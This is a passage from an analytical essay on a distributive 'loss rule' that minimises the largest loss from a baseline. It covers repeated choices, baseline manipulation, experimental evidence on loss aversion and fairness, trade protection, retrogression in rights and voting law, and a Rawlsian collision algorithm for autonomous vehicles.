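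Lotteries don't solve the problem of Dee's unavoidable loss. If Y has probability p and X has the rest, Dee's expected loss is 50 − p and Ed's is 48p. Dee's is always larger, so the expected-loss version of the rule minimizes hers by choosing Y for certain. The regret rule, applied to expected regret, would choose Y with probability 1/49.

O'Neill divided an estate using an imaginary lottery in which the claimants arrive in random order and each takes her full claim, or whatever is left. Each person then receives her average over all the possible orders, which for the three water users is 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. Since water is divisible, they can simply take these averages. If they were actually served in a random order instead, the person who held 300 would get nothing in three of the six possible orders.

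### Adding a floor

One way to repair the loss rule is to add a minimum level of welfare. The decision-maker first rules out any option that would leave somebody below the minimum, then chooses the remaining option in which the largest loss to any person is smallest. In the first example of P, Q and R, the loss rule selected Q, which lowered the worst-off person from 20 to 12. A minimum of 15 rules out Q and R and leaves P, which lowers her to 18.

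When the resource can be divided, a higher floor moves the result further from equal losses toward equal awards. If each of the three water users must have at least 40 units, the loss rule gives them 40, 40 and 120. If the floor is 66.7, they all receive the same amount. The floor could also differ from person to person. The reasonable lower bound, for example, reserves 33.3, 66.7 and 66.7 units, and dividing the remaining 33.3 by equal losses gives it all to the third person. The final amounts, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, happen to match those under the proportional rule.

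These repairs require more information. A floor on welfare is useful only if we can tell whether two people at 15 are equally badly off, which the plain loss rule doesn't require. A floor on water, income or medical care is easier to apply, but it protects people with unusual needs less well.

The bigger problem is that sometimes every option leaves someone below the floor. Suppose Dee and Ed both start at 60 and the floor is 30. X leaves them at 10 and 60, and Y leaves them at 11 and 12. If the decision-maker minimises the largest shortfall below the floor, she compares Dee's 20 under X with Dee's 19 under Y and chooses Y again, so Dee's position determines the choice just as it did under the loss rule.

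Counting the people below the floor gives the better answer here, since X leaves one person there and Y leaves two. But that method would also let one person fall from 20 to 0 to raise another from 29 to 30. Adding up the shortfalls avoids this mistake and still selects X, whose total shortfall is 20 compared with 37 for Y. As with the thousand losses of 9, the repair works because it adds losses together.

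### When the same choice comes up again

Suppose a decision-maker must repeatedly choose between a loss of 4 points for Ann and a loss of 5 points for Bob. If losses are measured from the start of each round, Ann's is always smaller, so the rule chooses it every time. After ten rounds, Ann has lost 40 points and Bob has lost none. Ann's total loss is much larger than the rule would have allowed anyone if it had been applied once to all ten rounds together.

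If the decision-maker keeps measuring losses from the original baseline, Ann takes the loss in the first round and Bob in the second, because a second loss would bring Ann's total to 8, while Bob's would be only 5. After ten rounds, Ann has taken six losses totaling 24, and Bob four totaling 20.

| After ten rounds | Ann's loss | Bob's loss | Largest loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New baseline each round | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
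| Original baseline | 24 | 20 | 24 | 44 |

Sharing the burden raises the total loss by 4 points because Bob loses more per turn. That increase is small compared with the drop in the largest loss, from 40 to 24.

Resetting the baseline doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose the water supply falls from 600 units to 400 and later from 400 to 200. Equal losses first takes 66.7 units from each person, leaving 33.3, 133.3 and 233.3. With these amounts as the new baseline, the second cut leaves 0, 50 and 150, the same as a single cut from 600 to 200. Thomson calls this property composition down. It holds here because everyone loses the same amount in the first cut, so resetting the baseline doesn't erase any difference between their past losses, whereas resetting it after Ann has lost 4 and Bob nothing does.

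A decision-maker who keeps the original baseline must also decide which losses to count. Suppose Bob loses 30 points through illness after the first round. To limit how far anyone falls for any reason, the decision-maker can compare everyone's present welfare with the original baseline. Bob is then so far behind that Ann has to bear the loss in each of the next seven rounds. To share out the burdens of a policy, the decision-maker can instead count only the losses that her own decisions have imposed. The illness is then excluded, and Ann and Bob continue to take turns.

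Neither method can use the same baseline forever. People die, others are born, and a record of what everyone had fifty years ago becomes a poor guide to what anyone has lost. A decision-maker might set a new baseline for each budget period or project, but during that period or project she should keep track of what Ann has already lost.

The order of decisions can also matter. Suppose that in one choice either Ann loses 6 or Bob loses 7, and in another either Ann loses 10 or Bob loses 12. If losses from both choices are measured from a single baseline, a decision-maker who takes the smaller choice first makes Ann lose 6 and then Bob lose 12. If she takes the larger one first, Ann loses 10 and Bob loses 7. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore favor Ann by starting with the smaller choice or Bob by starting with the larger one. Considering both choices together removes this power, and the loss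 rule then selects losses of 10 for Ann and 7 for Bob.

Resetting the baseline after every decision would make the order irrelevant in this case, but only because Ann would bear the loss both times. Resetting also lets someone get around the rule by splitting up a decision. If a project must take either 40 points from Ann or 5 points from each of ten neighbors, the loss rule takes them from the neighbors. A planner who wants Ann to bear the loss can divide the project into ten stages, each of which takes either 4 points from Ann or 5 from a different neighbor. If the baseline is reset at every stage, Ann loses points all ten times. If the original baseline stays in place, she loses points only at the first stage.

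### Changing the starting point

The loss rule also gives people a reason to raise their starting point before the decision, or to exaggerate it. If the person with 300 units of water can increase her holding to 350 before the shortage, equalizing losses gives her 175 of the remaining 200 units instead of 150, and the second person's share falls from 50 to 25. A department that expects next year's cuts to be calculated from this year's spending has the same reason to spend more now.

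If she raised her holding, she would gain nothing under equal awards and only 7.7 units under the proportional rule. She would also gain nothing under the regret rule, because she could not have received more than 200 units in either case.

People can also change the rule's choice by exaggerating their starting level. If Ed convinces the decision-maker that he started 3 points higher than he did, his losses appear to be 3 under X and 51 under Y. The largest loss is then 50 under X and 51 under Y, so the loss rule selects X, and Ed avoids a real loss of 48 points. Dee can reverse the decision again by adding 2 points to her own starting level. Neither lie affects the regret rule, which compares the available results with one another and doesn't use starting levels.

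People can also split or combine their claims. *Bankruptcy Models* (York College, CUNY, 2016) asks whether a claimant who pretends to be two people would receive more. If the holder of 300 units poses as two people with 150 each, equal awards gives the pair 100 units instead of the 66.7 she would have received alone. Equal losses also gives the pair 100, but that is less than the 150 she would have received alone under that rule. Equal losses instead rewards combining. If the first two users present themselves as one household with 300 units, they receive 100 between them, twice as much as before. Under the proportional rule, neither splitting nor combining changes the total a group receives. Individuals can't easily do either, but companies, households and government departments can.

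Gauthier's proviso was supposed to stop people from improving their bargaining position at others' expense, but Fishkin thought that a "dynamic status quo" left a loophole in it. He saw the same weakness in Buchanan's theory. He imagines two people who discover the loophole and take turns giving dinner parties, so that each gives the other a chance to extort money from an unsuspecting third guest without either of them violating the proviso.

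A decision-maker can make such tactics harder by fixing the baseline at a date before anyone knew about the coming choice, or by averaging several earlier years. The baseline for the person who raised her water holding to 350 would then be 300 again, and the department's last-minute spending would have little effect. But an earlier date also leaves out honest changes. Someone who has since moved into the area, or whose family has grown, may now depend on water that the baseline doesn't include.

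## Do people and institutions already protect against losses first?

Many people object more strongly to taking something away than to withholding it. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have asked people to judge price rises, new laws, transfers between strangers and pension cuts. The answers show concern about losses, but they don't establish that people follow the loss rule, because a person can care about losses without minimising the largest one.

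A person may give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion, and still add up all the gains and losses. Or she may refuse to do anything that makes somebody worse off, however much others would gain. The loss rule differs from both because it compares losses person by person and includes those that will happen if nobody acts.

Two earlier examples show how the three differ. In one, a reform takes 40 points from an owner and gives 10 to each of nine workers. If losses count double, the owner's loss counts as 80 against gains of 90, and the reform goes ahead. In the other, a patient loses 15 points and a man loses 20 if she is treated, while she loses 40 if she is not. Doubled, the losses come to 70 with treatment and 80 without.

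| | Carry out the reform? | Treat the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Count losses double and add up | Yes | Yes |
| Never impose a loss | No | No |
| Minimise the largest loss | No | Yes |

People who turn down a reform like the first in an experiment might be following the loss rule, or they might just dislike imposing losses. To tell which, the experiment has to give them a choice in which somebody loses whichever option they pick.

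### How much more do losses weigh?

Loss aversion became famous through prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Researchers usually measure it with gambles. Someone with a loss aversion coefficient of 2 will accept a coin flip that could lose her $10 only if she could win at least $20.

Brown, Imai, Vieider and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 2.1. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalysed the raw data from a much smaller set of studies and found about 1.3. The size of the effect is still in dispute, but both analyses find that losses weigh more than gains on average.

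Neither figure comes close to supporting the loss rule. A person who adds up gains and losses would reject the owner's reform only if her coefficient were above 2.25. With nine thousand workers, the threshold would be 2,250, but the loss rule would still reject the reform. Most of these estimates also concern people's choices about their own money, and someone who hates losing $10 herself may be willing to take $10 from a stranger.

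### Fair prices and fair wages

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied what people think firms may fairly do to others. They surveyed randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone, usually got 100 to 200 answers to each question, and never asked the same person both versions of a paired question.

In one pair of survey questions, a photocopying shop paid its employee $9 an hour, but unemployment rose and other shops began hiring equally good workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83% of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, 73% found it acceptable. Most respondents thought the current employee was entitled to the old wage but a replacement was not.

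Kahneman and colleagues call the existing terms a "reference transaction". On their account, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to those terms, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may impose a loss on them to protect that profit, but not to increase it. For example, 77% of respondents thought it unfair for a profitable company to cut wages by 5% because cheaper workers were available, while only 32% objected to a cut when the company was losing money.

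This gives losses a special role, but it doesn't minimise the largest loss. Some of the verdicts do agree with the loss rule. When the wholesale price of lettuce rose by 30 cents a head, 79% of respondents let the grocer add 30 cents to his price, which spreads one large loss over many customers. But respondents were just as lenient when one person's loss moved to another. In one question, a landlord raised the rent to cover his higher costs, and his only tenant, who lived on a fixed income, would have to move out. Splitting a $40 monthly increase, for example, would have left each of them $20 worse off, but 75% of the 151 respondents let the landlord pass on the whole increase in his costs. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that such judgments "do not reflect distributional concerns".

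Respondents were also less strict about gains. When a factory's cost of making a table fell by $20, 53% thought it acceptable to keep the price the same. Customers could object to paying more than before, but only about half of respondents thought customers were entitled to a lower price.

### Voting against reforms that help

Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, looked for people who would vote against a law even though they thought it would do good. They described six proposals, including compulsory flu vaccination, a ban on television advertising by politicians and a tax that would double the price of gasoline.

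In the first experiment, with 51 participants, 80% thought the vaccination law would improve matters but only 69% would vote for it. For the gasoline tax, the figures were 58% and 47%. At least 35% would vote for the tax despite thinking it would immediately make some people worse off, since 88% thought it would do so and 47% would vote for it. These participants were not strictly refusing to impose losses, although the gap between judging a reform beneficial and voting for it looks like such a refusal.

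The second experiment asked 69 people to choose their reasons from a list. Most would not vote for the gasoline tax, and about half of those opponents did not claim that it would do as much harm as good. Of these 20, 75% said the tax would make some group worse off and 85% said it would distribute the costs unfairly. Thirty people opposed the vaccination law without claiming that it would do as much harm as good. Only 27% of them said it would make some group worse off, while 90% said it took away a choice that people ought to be able to make.

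When Baron and Jurney asked another 249 people to explain themselves in their own words, few of those who opposed a law they considered beneficial gave harm itself as their main reason. The share was 19% for the gasoline tax and no more than 8% for any other proposal. Rights were the most common substantive objection to most of the proposals. It was also fairly rare for people to oppose a proposal they judged beneficial (10% of cases) or support one they judged harmful (2.2%).

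Participants slightly favored the status quo, as they were more willing to keep a law than to pass it. In the last experiment, average support for the laws was 67% when the vote was on repeal and 63% when it was on adoption, after adjusting for how beneficial people thought the laws were.

Jonathan Baron later tested choices that did not involve rights or coercion. *Blind justice* (Baron 1995) reports experiments about harming one group to help another, which *Do no harm* (Baron 1996) summarises. Participants imagined ruling an island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers. The island's only trading partner had made a final offer. Most participants would not accept an offer that cut one group's income by more than a small amount, even if the other group would gain much more. The same people agreed that the loss would affect the losers less than the gain would affect the winners.

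This is the clearest evidence that people refuse to impose losses for the sake of larger gains, although they did accept small losses. The loss rule would reject every such offer, as long as the island could carry on as before.

When people refuse an option, they often use a different baseline from the loss rule's. In a study by Ritov and Baron that Baron describes, a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu, and a vaccine would remove that risk but could be fatal. Most participants would not vaccinate unless the vaccine's risk was well below 9 in 10,000. The reluctant participants accepted a risk of about 5 in 10,000 on average. Measured from the present, when the child is alive, death from flu and death from the vaccine are the same loss, so the loss rule would favor the vaccine at any risk below 10 in 10,000. The reluctant participants gave more weight to a death they would cause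 than to one they would allow. Baron reports that the share of people who make this distinction ranges from none to over 90%, depending on the scenario.

### Moving money between strangers

Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022), in *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, asked participants with nothing to gain whether to move money between two strangers. A coin toss had given one stranger $5 and the other $15. In one version, the strangers already knew what they had received. In the other, they would learn only the final amount.

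The experiment ran in ten sessions with 2,352 participants, mostly online and mostly with hypothetical money. When the strangers didn't know their starting amounts, participants moved $4.35 on average, close to the $5 that would make the strangers equal. When the strangers did know, participants moved about $0.75 less. Most of the difference came from people who moved nothing, whose share rose from 12% to about 25%.

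Leaving the money alone would have cost neither stranger anything, so the loss rule requires a transfer of zero, whatever we assume about how money affects welfare. About three quarters of participants broke the rule even when the richer stranger knew he had $15 to lose, and most of them divided the money equally.

The experiment also helps separate having something from expecting to keep it. Both versions started from the same division, so a participant who wanted to protect present holdings should have treated both versions alike. Participants were more cautious when the richer stranger could be disappointed, which fits Bentham's argument about expectations better than a principle of protecting the status quo.

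The reference effect was smaller than the effect of merit. In a separate session, participants moved $1.81 less when the strangers' amounts depended on their answers to exam questions instead of a coin toss. The reference effect persisted when participants had a one-in-ten chance of moving real money. It was weaker when the strangers had heard in advance that their amounts might change. In a representative American panel, it was similar in size but not statistically significant.

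In an earlier version of the study, Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2015) suggested that people project their own aversion to losses onto others. But in the 2022 version, people who showed more loss aversion in their own choices did not respond more strongly to what the strangers knew, although the measures of loss aversion were poor. For now, there is little reason to treat the reluctance to impose losses as a by-product of loss aversion.

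Charité and colleagues also asked what tax rate a man should pay after a takeover of his firm had doubled his salary to $250,000. Participants chose a rate 1 to 2 percentage points lower if the raise came five years ago than if it came this year. They may have wanted to protect an income he was used to, but they may also have assumed that he had a mortgage by now, or had earned the salary by working there longer.

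### Dividing a cut

Bosmans and Schokkaert's *Equality preference in the claims problem* (2009) is the most direct test of the loss rule. It gave economics and business students in Belgium and Germany nine problems in which somebody had to lose. In one version, which 276 students answered, three owners of a firm had agreed on different salaries, but the firm could not pay them in full that month. In the other, which 272 answered, a government could not pay three pensioners what their contributions entitled them to. The students chose the fairest division from a list.

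As with the water, the equal-losses division minimises the largest loss of money. These are four of the nine problems, in euros.

| Claims | Amount left | Equal losses | Chose equal losses (firm / pensions) | Chose proportional (firm / pensions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 | 4,500 | 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 31% / 29% | 49% / 43% |
| 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 | 1,500 | 0, 500, 1,000 | 5% / 3% | 54% / 43% |
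| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 | 3,000 | 0, 1,000, 2,000 | 4% / 2% | 73% / 66% |
| 500, 2,000, 3,500 | 1,500 | 0, 0, 1,500 | 4% / 3% | 63% / 43% |

Nearly a third of the students chose equal losses when it took €500 from everybody and left everybody with at least €1,000. Almost none chose it when it left someone with nothing. Only 2% of students in the firm version and 1% in the pensions version chose it in all nine problems, compared with 36% and 19% who always chose the proportional division. No student chose equal awards in all nine, and most students didn't follow any single rule throughout.

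The students also divided pensions more equally than salaries, especially when some awards would fall below €500, which was close to the guaranteed minimum income in both countries. Several wrote that they wanted everyone to have enough to live on. That supports adding a floor to the loss rule, though the students preferred proportional cuts above it.

These were divisions of money, but the loss rule is about welfare. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the rule again recommends proportional cuts. If welfare levels off faster than that, the rule can also explain why many students gave the smallest claimant a larger share when less money was left. Suppose welfare is minus one divided by income, and the claims are €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000. The loss rule then gives the smallest claimant 19% of the total when €4,500 is left, 23% when €3,000 is left and 27% when €1,500 is left, compared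 with a proportional share of 17%.

The students clearly rejected equal losses of money, but some of them may have wanted to equalise losses of welfare. To test that, a researcher would also have to ask them how much good they thought each sum would do. The $5 and $15 experiment can't be reinterpreted this way, because most people imposed a loss that they could have avoided altogether.

### Protecting industries

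Governments often shield groups from losses at a cost to everyone else. In *Trade Policy and Economic Welfare* (1974), the economist Max Corden called this the "conservative social welfare function". Governments try to avoid any significant fall in the real income of a significant section of the community, and they give little weight to increases. Corden thought this explained a good deal of trade policy, including tariffs that protect an industry when imports surge.

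Corden's principle covers only large losses to sizeable groups, such as steelworkers or farmers. It does not protect a worker whose small firm closes for unrelated reasons. Corden accepted that governments could impose losses when they had very good reasons or could hardly avoid it. He set no minimum income, so a well-paid group facing a large fall in income has a stronger claim than a poor group whose income is steady.

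A tariff usually raises prices slightly for millions of consumers to save a few thousand people from losing their jobs. The loss rule would approve the tariff no matter how many consumers there were, because each of them loses less than a steelworker who is laid off. Corden's function assigns weights, so a large enough total cost to consumers could outweigh the workers' losses.

Trade law also puts a time limit on the protection. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards lets a country restrict imports that cause "serious injury" to a domestic industry, but normally for no more than four years, or eight with an extension. This gives workers time to adjust without giving them a permanent claim to their old incomes.

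Corden also gave reasons for the policy. It seems unfair for a government to deliberately cause someone a large loss, and people who dislike risk may welcome a promise that it will not. But governments can favor the status quo without caring about losses, for example if the groups that benefit from it are easier to organize. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) identified another cause, uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose.

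Suppose a reform would give $5 each to 51 voters and cost the other 49 voters $1 each. Suppose also that 49 of the winners know they will win, while the other 51 voters know only that two of them will. Each of those 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so they all vote against the reform and defeat it. If it had already passed, the 51 winners would have voted to keep it. Voters keep the status quo in both cases, although each cares only about her own expected income. The survival of a protective policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks losses deserve priority.

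### Steps backward in human rights

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, commits governments to realise rights such as health, housing and social security progressively, as far as their resources allow. Under General Comment No. 3 (1990), issued by the committee that monitors the treaty, "deliberately retrogressive measures", which set these rights back, require the most careful consideration. A government must fully justify such measures in light of all the rights in the treaty and the full use of its available resources.

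Only losses of the rights in the treaty count here. A rich taxpayer's loss of income has no comparable protection, so a government that raises taxes to keep clinics open is not taking a retrogressive measure. A severe shortage of money can justify cuts, but the government has to show that it considered the alternatives. In a 2012 letter on austerity, the committee's chair added that cuts should be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and should not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people.

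Apart from the test, General Comment No. 3 says that every government has a "minimum core obligation" to provide essential levels of each right, including basic food, primary health care, shelter and education. This minimum is absolute, so a country that has always left many people hungry cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody is hungrier than last year. Above the minimum, keeping things as they are would satisfy the loss rule but may not satisfy the treaty, which requires progress.

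Latvia's Constitutional Court decided a case of this kind in December 2009, during a financial crisis. Parliament had cut state pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who were still working. The court asked whether the government had a good enough reason for breaking its promise, and whether it had tried to limit the harm. It struck down the cuts, partly because Parliament had not properly examined less restrictive alternatives. The court didn't rule that pensions could never fall, or look for the pensioner who would lose most.

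### Retrogression in voting law

American voting law once had a purer test against the status quo. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and localities, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. They had to show that a change would not deny or abridge the right to vote because of race. The statute did not specify what a new rule should be compared with.

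In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act was meant to prevent "retrogression" in the position of racial minorities. Black residents made up about 45% of New Orleans and 35% of its registered voters, but they were not a clear majority of the voters in any of the city's five council districts. A new plan gave them such a majority in one district. A lower court had rejected the plan because it still left Black voters with less influence than their numbers warranted. The Supreme Court disagreed because the plan improved their position.

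Section 5 protected the voting power of minority groups rather than individual voters, and white voters could not use it to challenge the loss of a district. This made it closer to a rule for the worse-off than to the loss rule, which would count both sides' losses. Section 5 left little room for overriding reasons, though under its guidance the Justice Department considered whether a less retrogressive plan was reasonably possible, which allowed for losses that population changes had made unavoidable.

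The test set no minimum level of representation, so any such guarantee had to come from the Constitution or other parts of the Act. In *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000), about a fifth of the people in a Louisiana parish were Black, but none of the school board's 12 districts had a Black majority under either the old plan or the new one. The Court held that Section 5 did not block even a plan with a discriminatory purpose unless the purpose was to make minority voters worse off, so it did not protect a minority that had no electoral power to lose.

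The Court did place one limit on the baseline. In *Abrams v. Johnson* (1997), it refused to measure retrogression from an unconstitutional Georgia districting plan and used an earlier lawful plan instead. The loss rule measures losses from the status quo even when the status quo is unlawful.

In *Georgia v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Court let states weigh a loss of districts that minority voters controlled against a gain in districts where they had some influence. In 2006, Congress rejected that approach and the Bossier Parish decision by protecting minority voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates and forbidding any discriminatory purpose. But *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because the formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5 is still law, but since then it has applied only where a court orders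 a jurisdiction to seek approval.

### From what people accept to what is right

Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that the opinions they recorded were correct. They thought that a reference transaction serves as a standard "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and that terms that seem unfair at first may in time become the reference. If people come to accept whatever has lasted, they would have approved of a different status quo had it lasted instead, so their approval can't show that the present one deserves protection.

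An argument that gives weight to what people are used to will favor those who are used to having more. Charité and colleagues recall that Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in the 1940s, heard white Southerners use such an argument to defend Black poverty, saying that Black people were used to living on little.

Baron goes further and regards "do no harm" as a rule of thumb that people apply too widely, since they follow it even when they agree that the result is worse for the people affected. But following it in those cases is a mistake only if morality consists of producing the best consequences, as he believes. The experiments can't settle whether it does. A participant who turned down the island's trade offer could have judged the consequences correctly and still thought it wrong to achieve them at the bean growers' expense.

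Evidence about how people react to losses can matter even to a decision-maker who rejects their moral views, because imposing a loss can cause further harm, such as resentment over a wage cut or distress over a broken promise.

Charité and colleagues point out that the harm from such losses changes over time. A rich person who has lost income gradually gets used to having less, so the disappointment fades while the benefit to poorer people can continue. She may also expect more firmly to keep the money the longer she holds it, which is a reason to redistribute early. A decision-maker who gave full weight to people's reference points could therefore still take a great deal from the owner at 90.

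## How would the rule decide in an unavoidable car collision?

An autonomous car that can't stop in time may have to choose whom to endanger, with no time for anyone to bargain or consent. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposes that the car follow maximin. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each maneuver, then takes the maneuver whose lowest chance is highest. If the lowest chances tie, it compares the next lowest, and so on. If every comparison ties, it chooses at random.

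The level rule and the loss rule work on chances of survival in the same way as on measures of how well a life goes, though a chance of survival isn't such a measure. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post explaining the proposal, gives an example in which four pedestrians step out in front of a car with one passenger. The car hits all four if it slows down without turning, and hits a wall if it swerves. Everyone's chance of survival beforehand is 0.99.

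| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Largest drop | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The algorithm slows down, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. If the two low figures were swapped, it would swerve. The number of pedestrians makes no difference, so it would also slow down if there were forty.

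Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies to this. The first is that people who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian might favor maximin. The second is that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The first reply depends on what people know when they choose, and the second would excuse almost any rule.

The number of people harmed can matter in a tie, depending on how the car breaks it. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) says that his earlier method set aside every tied value at once. In a standard trolley case, where either one person or five must suffer the same harm, the car would then pick at random. He gave up this method because it ranks (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. The book instead uses leximin, which sets aside one tied value at a time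 and so spares the five. But estimated chances of survival will rarely tie exactly. If the five would each have a 0.050 chance of surviving being hit and the one would have a 0.049 chance, leximin protects the one.

Engineers told Leben that such dilemmas will rarely arise. He replied that American drivers had about 30,000 fatal crashes a year, so cars ten times as safe would still have about 3,000. Few of those would be dilemmas. But a car also compares possible collisions when it decides how much room to give a cyclist or a bus, and small differences add up over trillions of miles.

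### States or changes?

The 2017 algorithm uses only the chance of survival that each maneuver leaves a person with, while the book compares how much each action would change what people have. Leben takes the idea of primary goods from Rawls and lists them as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. His "ethics engine" subtracts what each person has now from what she would have after each action, and applies leximin to the differences. Two people may both end up with 50 units, he writes, but "one player is worse-off if she started off with more units".

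In one of Leben's examples, one person has a health score of 90 and five others have 5. The first action would put everybody at 30, while the second would raise the healthy person to 99 and the others to 10. The level rule selects the first action because the lowest score is 30 instead of 10, but Leben's engine selects the second because the first takes 60 points from the healthy person.

Leben argues that people behind a veil of ignorance would care about gains and losses as well as final amounts, and he sees no way for a Rawlsian to dismiss this. But Rawls did dismiss it when he chose an equal division as his baseline. Leben also anticipates the worry that the rich will count as worst off because they have the most to lose. He answers that wealth beyond essential resources isn't a primary good, but that doesn't help with his own example, which is about health.

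The engine counts gains too, so it follows the signed version of the loss rule. In another of Leben's examples, Ethan has 12 units and Sean has 34. The first option would leave them with 33 and 48, which are gains of 21 and 14. The second would leave them with 28 and 59, which are gains of 16 and 25. (The book misprints the 16 as 14, but the choice is the same.) The engine selects the second option, which gives Ethan 5 fewer units than the first and gives Sean, who already has more, an extra 11. The level rule would select the first option, and a rule that counted only losses would treat the two options as tied.

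In Leben's account of collisions, the car gives each person an "h-value", a risk of fatal harm between 0 and 1, based on the speed and angle of the impact, the person's age and size, and how well protected she is. A path without a collision scores 0, and the car takes the path whose highest h-value is lowest. The choice of baseline is easy to miss here because nearly everyone on a road has a chance of survival close to 1 before the emergency, and the level and loss rules agree when everyone starts equal. In the example with the four pedestrians, the largest drop in anyone's chance of survival is 0.94 if the car slows down and 0.98 if it swerves, so the loss rule also favors slowing down.

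### A patient and a pedestrian

The rules can give different results if one person is already in danger. Suppose an ambulance is carrying a patient with a 0.50 chance of survival, and the car behind it can't stop in time. If the car brakes in a straight line, it bumps the ambulance and lowers the patient's chance to 0.45. If it swerves, it hits a healthy pedestrian, whose chance falls from 1.0 to 0.55.

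| | Patient | Pedestrian | Lowest chance | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emergency | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | |
| Brake | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Under the level rule, the car swerves, because the patient is worse off than the pedestrian whichever maneuver it makes, and swerving gives her a better chance of survival. Under the loss rule, the car brakes. It also brakes under the regret rule, because each person could keep her present chance under one of the two maneuvers and so has no unavoidable loss. Braking also has more expected survivors, 1.45 against 1.05 for swerving.

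The 2017 algorithm would swerve if its inputs included the patient's illness. The book's h-values probably favor braking, because speed, angle and protection indicate how dangerous the crash is, not how ill someone was beforehand. If an h-value instead measured a person's total risk of dying, the highest would be 0.55 for braking and 0.50 for swerving, so the car would swerve.

Most people would probably brake here, but the loss rule can also be hard on the patient, because the lower someone's initial chance of survival, the less the rule can protect it. Suppose the patient's chance is only 0.20. Braking would kill her for certain, while swerving would leave her chance unchanged and lower the pedestrian's to 0.79. The loss rule requires braking, because the patient can lose only 0.20 and the pedestrian would lose 0.21. The expected number of survivors is almost the same, 1.00 with braking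 and 0.99 with swerving, but braking takes away the patient's only chance to spare the pedestrian a moderate risk.

A real car would seldom have data on a patient's prognosis. Leben lets the car use average values for age and size when it can't detect them. If it also assumed that everybody was healthy before the crash, it would estimate the patient's chance of survival after the bump at about 0.90, and it would then brake under both rules.

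### Years of life instead of chances

Two people with the same chance of survival can have very different amounts of life at stake. Leben considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by her remaining quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted for health. He thinks people behind the veil would favor the survival of someone with more of these years left. But he hesitates to build this into a car, because it comes close to weighing people's lives by their social value and would probably cause outrage.

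Whether the weighting favors people with more years left depends on the baseline. Suppose the patient is 20, again has a 0.50 chance of recovering, and would live another 50 years if she did. The pedestrian is a man of 80 who would live another 5. If the car brakes, the patient can expect 22.5 more years and the pedestrian 5. If it swerves, the patient can expect 25 and the pedestrian 2.75. Under the level rule, the car now brakes to protect the pedestrian, because he has fewer expected years left. Under the loss rule, it swerves, because braking would take 2.5 expected years from the patient and swerving would take only 2.25 from the pedestrian.

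Lifetime welfare includes the years people have already had. Assuming every year is equally good, the patient can expect a total of 42.5 years if the car brakes and 45 if it swerves, while the pedestrian can expect more than 80 either way. The level rule therefore requires the car to swerve.

| What the car compares | Level rule | Loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | Swerve | Brake |
| Expected years still to come | Brake | Swerve |
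| Expected length of whole life | Swerve | Swerve |

Years already lived don't affect the loss rule, because they are part of both the starting point and the result. The level rule's answer depends on whether we count them. If both people were 40 and would otherwise live another 40 years, the loss rule would still favor braking, since the patient would lose 2 expected years and the pedestrian 18.

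### Objections to the algorithm

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, questions whether people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose maximin for collisions. Rawls had them distribute primary goods. Survival is a primary good, but a chance of survival may not be. If it isn't, they are choosing between gambles rather than distributions of primary goods.

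If the rule were applied to survival itself, the maneuvers would tie in most collisions, because the worst possible result of each is that somebody dies. Another version of the rule averages the largest loss over the possible results. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, this average is the probability that at least one person dies. In the example with the four pedestrians, that probability is 0.990 if the car swerves. If it slows down, the probability is above 0.999 if the pedestrians' fates are independent, but about 0.95 if they all live or die together. This version therefore favors swerving if their fates are independent and slowing down if they all live or die together. A designer would have to decide whether the choice should depend on how the pedestrians' fates are related.

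Keeling also draws on continuity, a condition of expected utility theory. If someone prefers C to B and B to A, continuity requires her to accept a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, over B for certain. Maximin violates this condition because it rules out any chance of A when B is certain, as in Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago.

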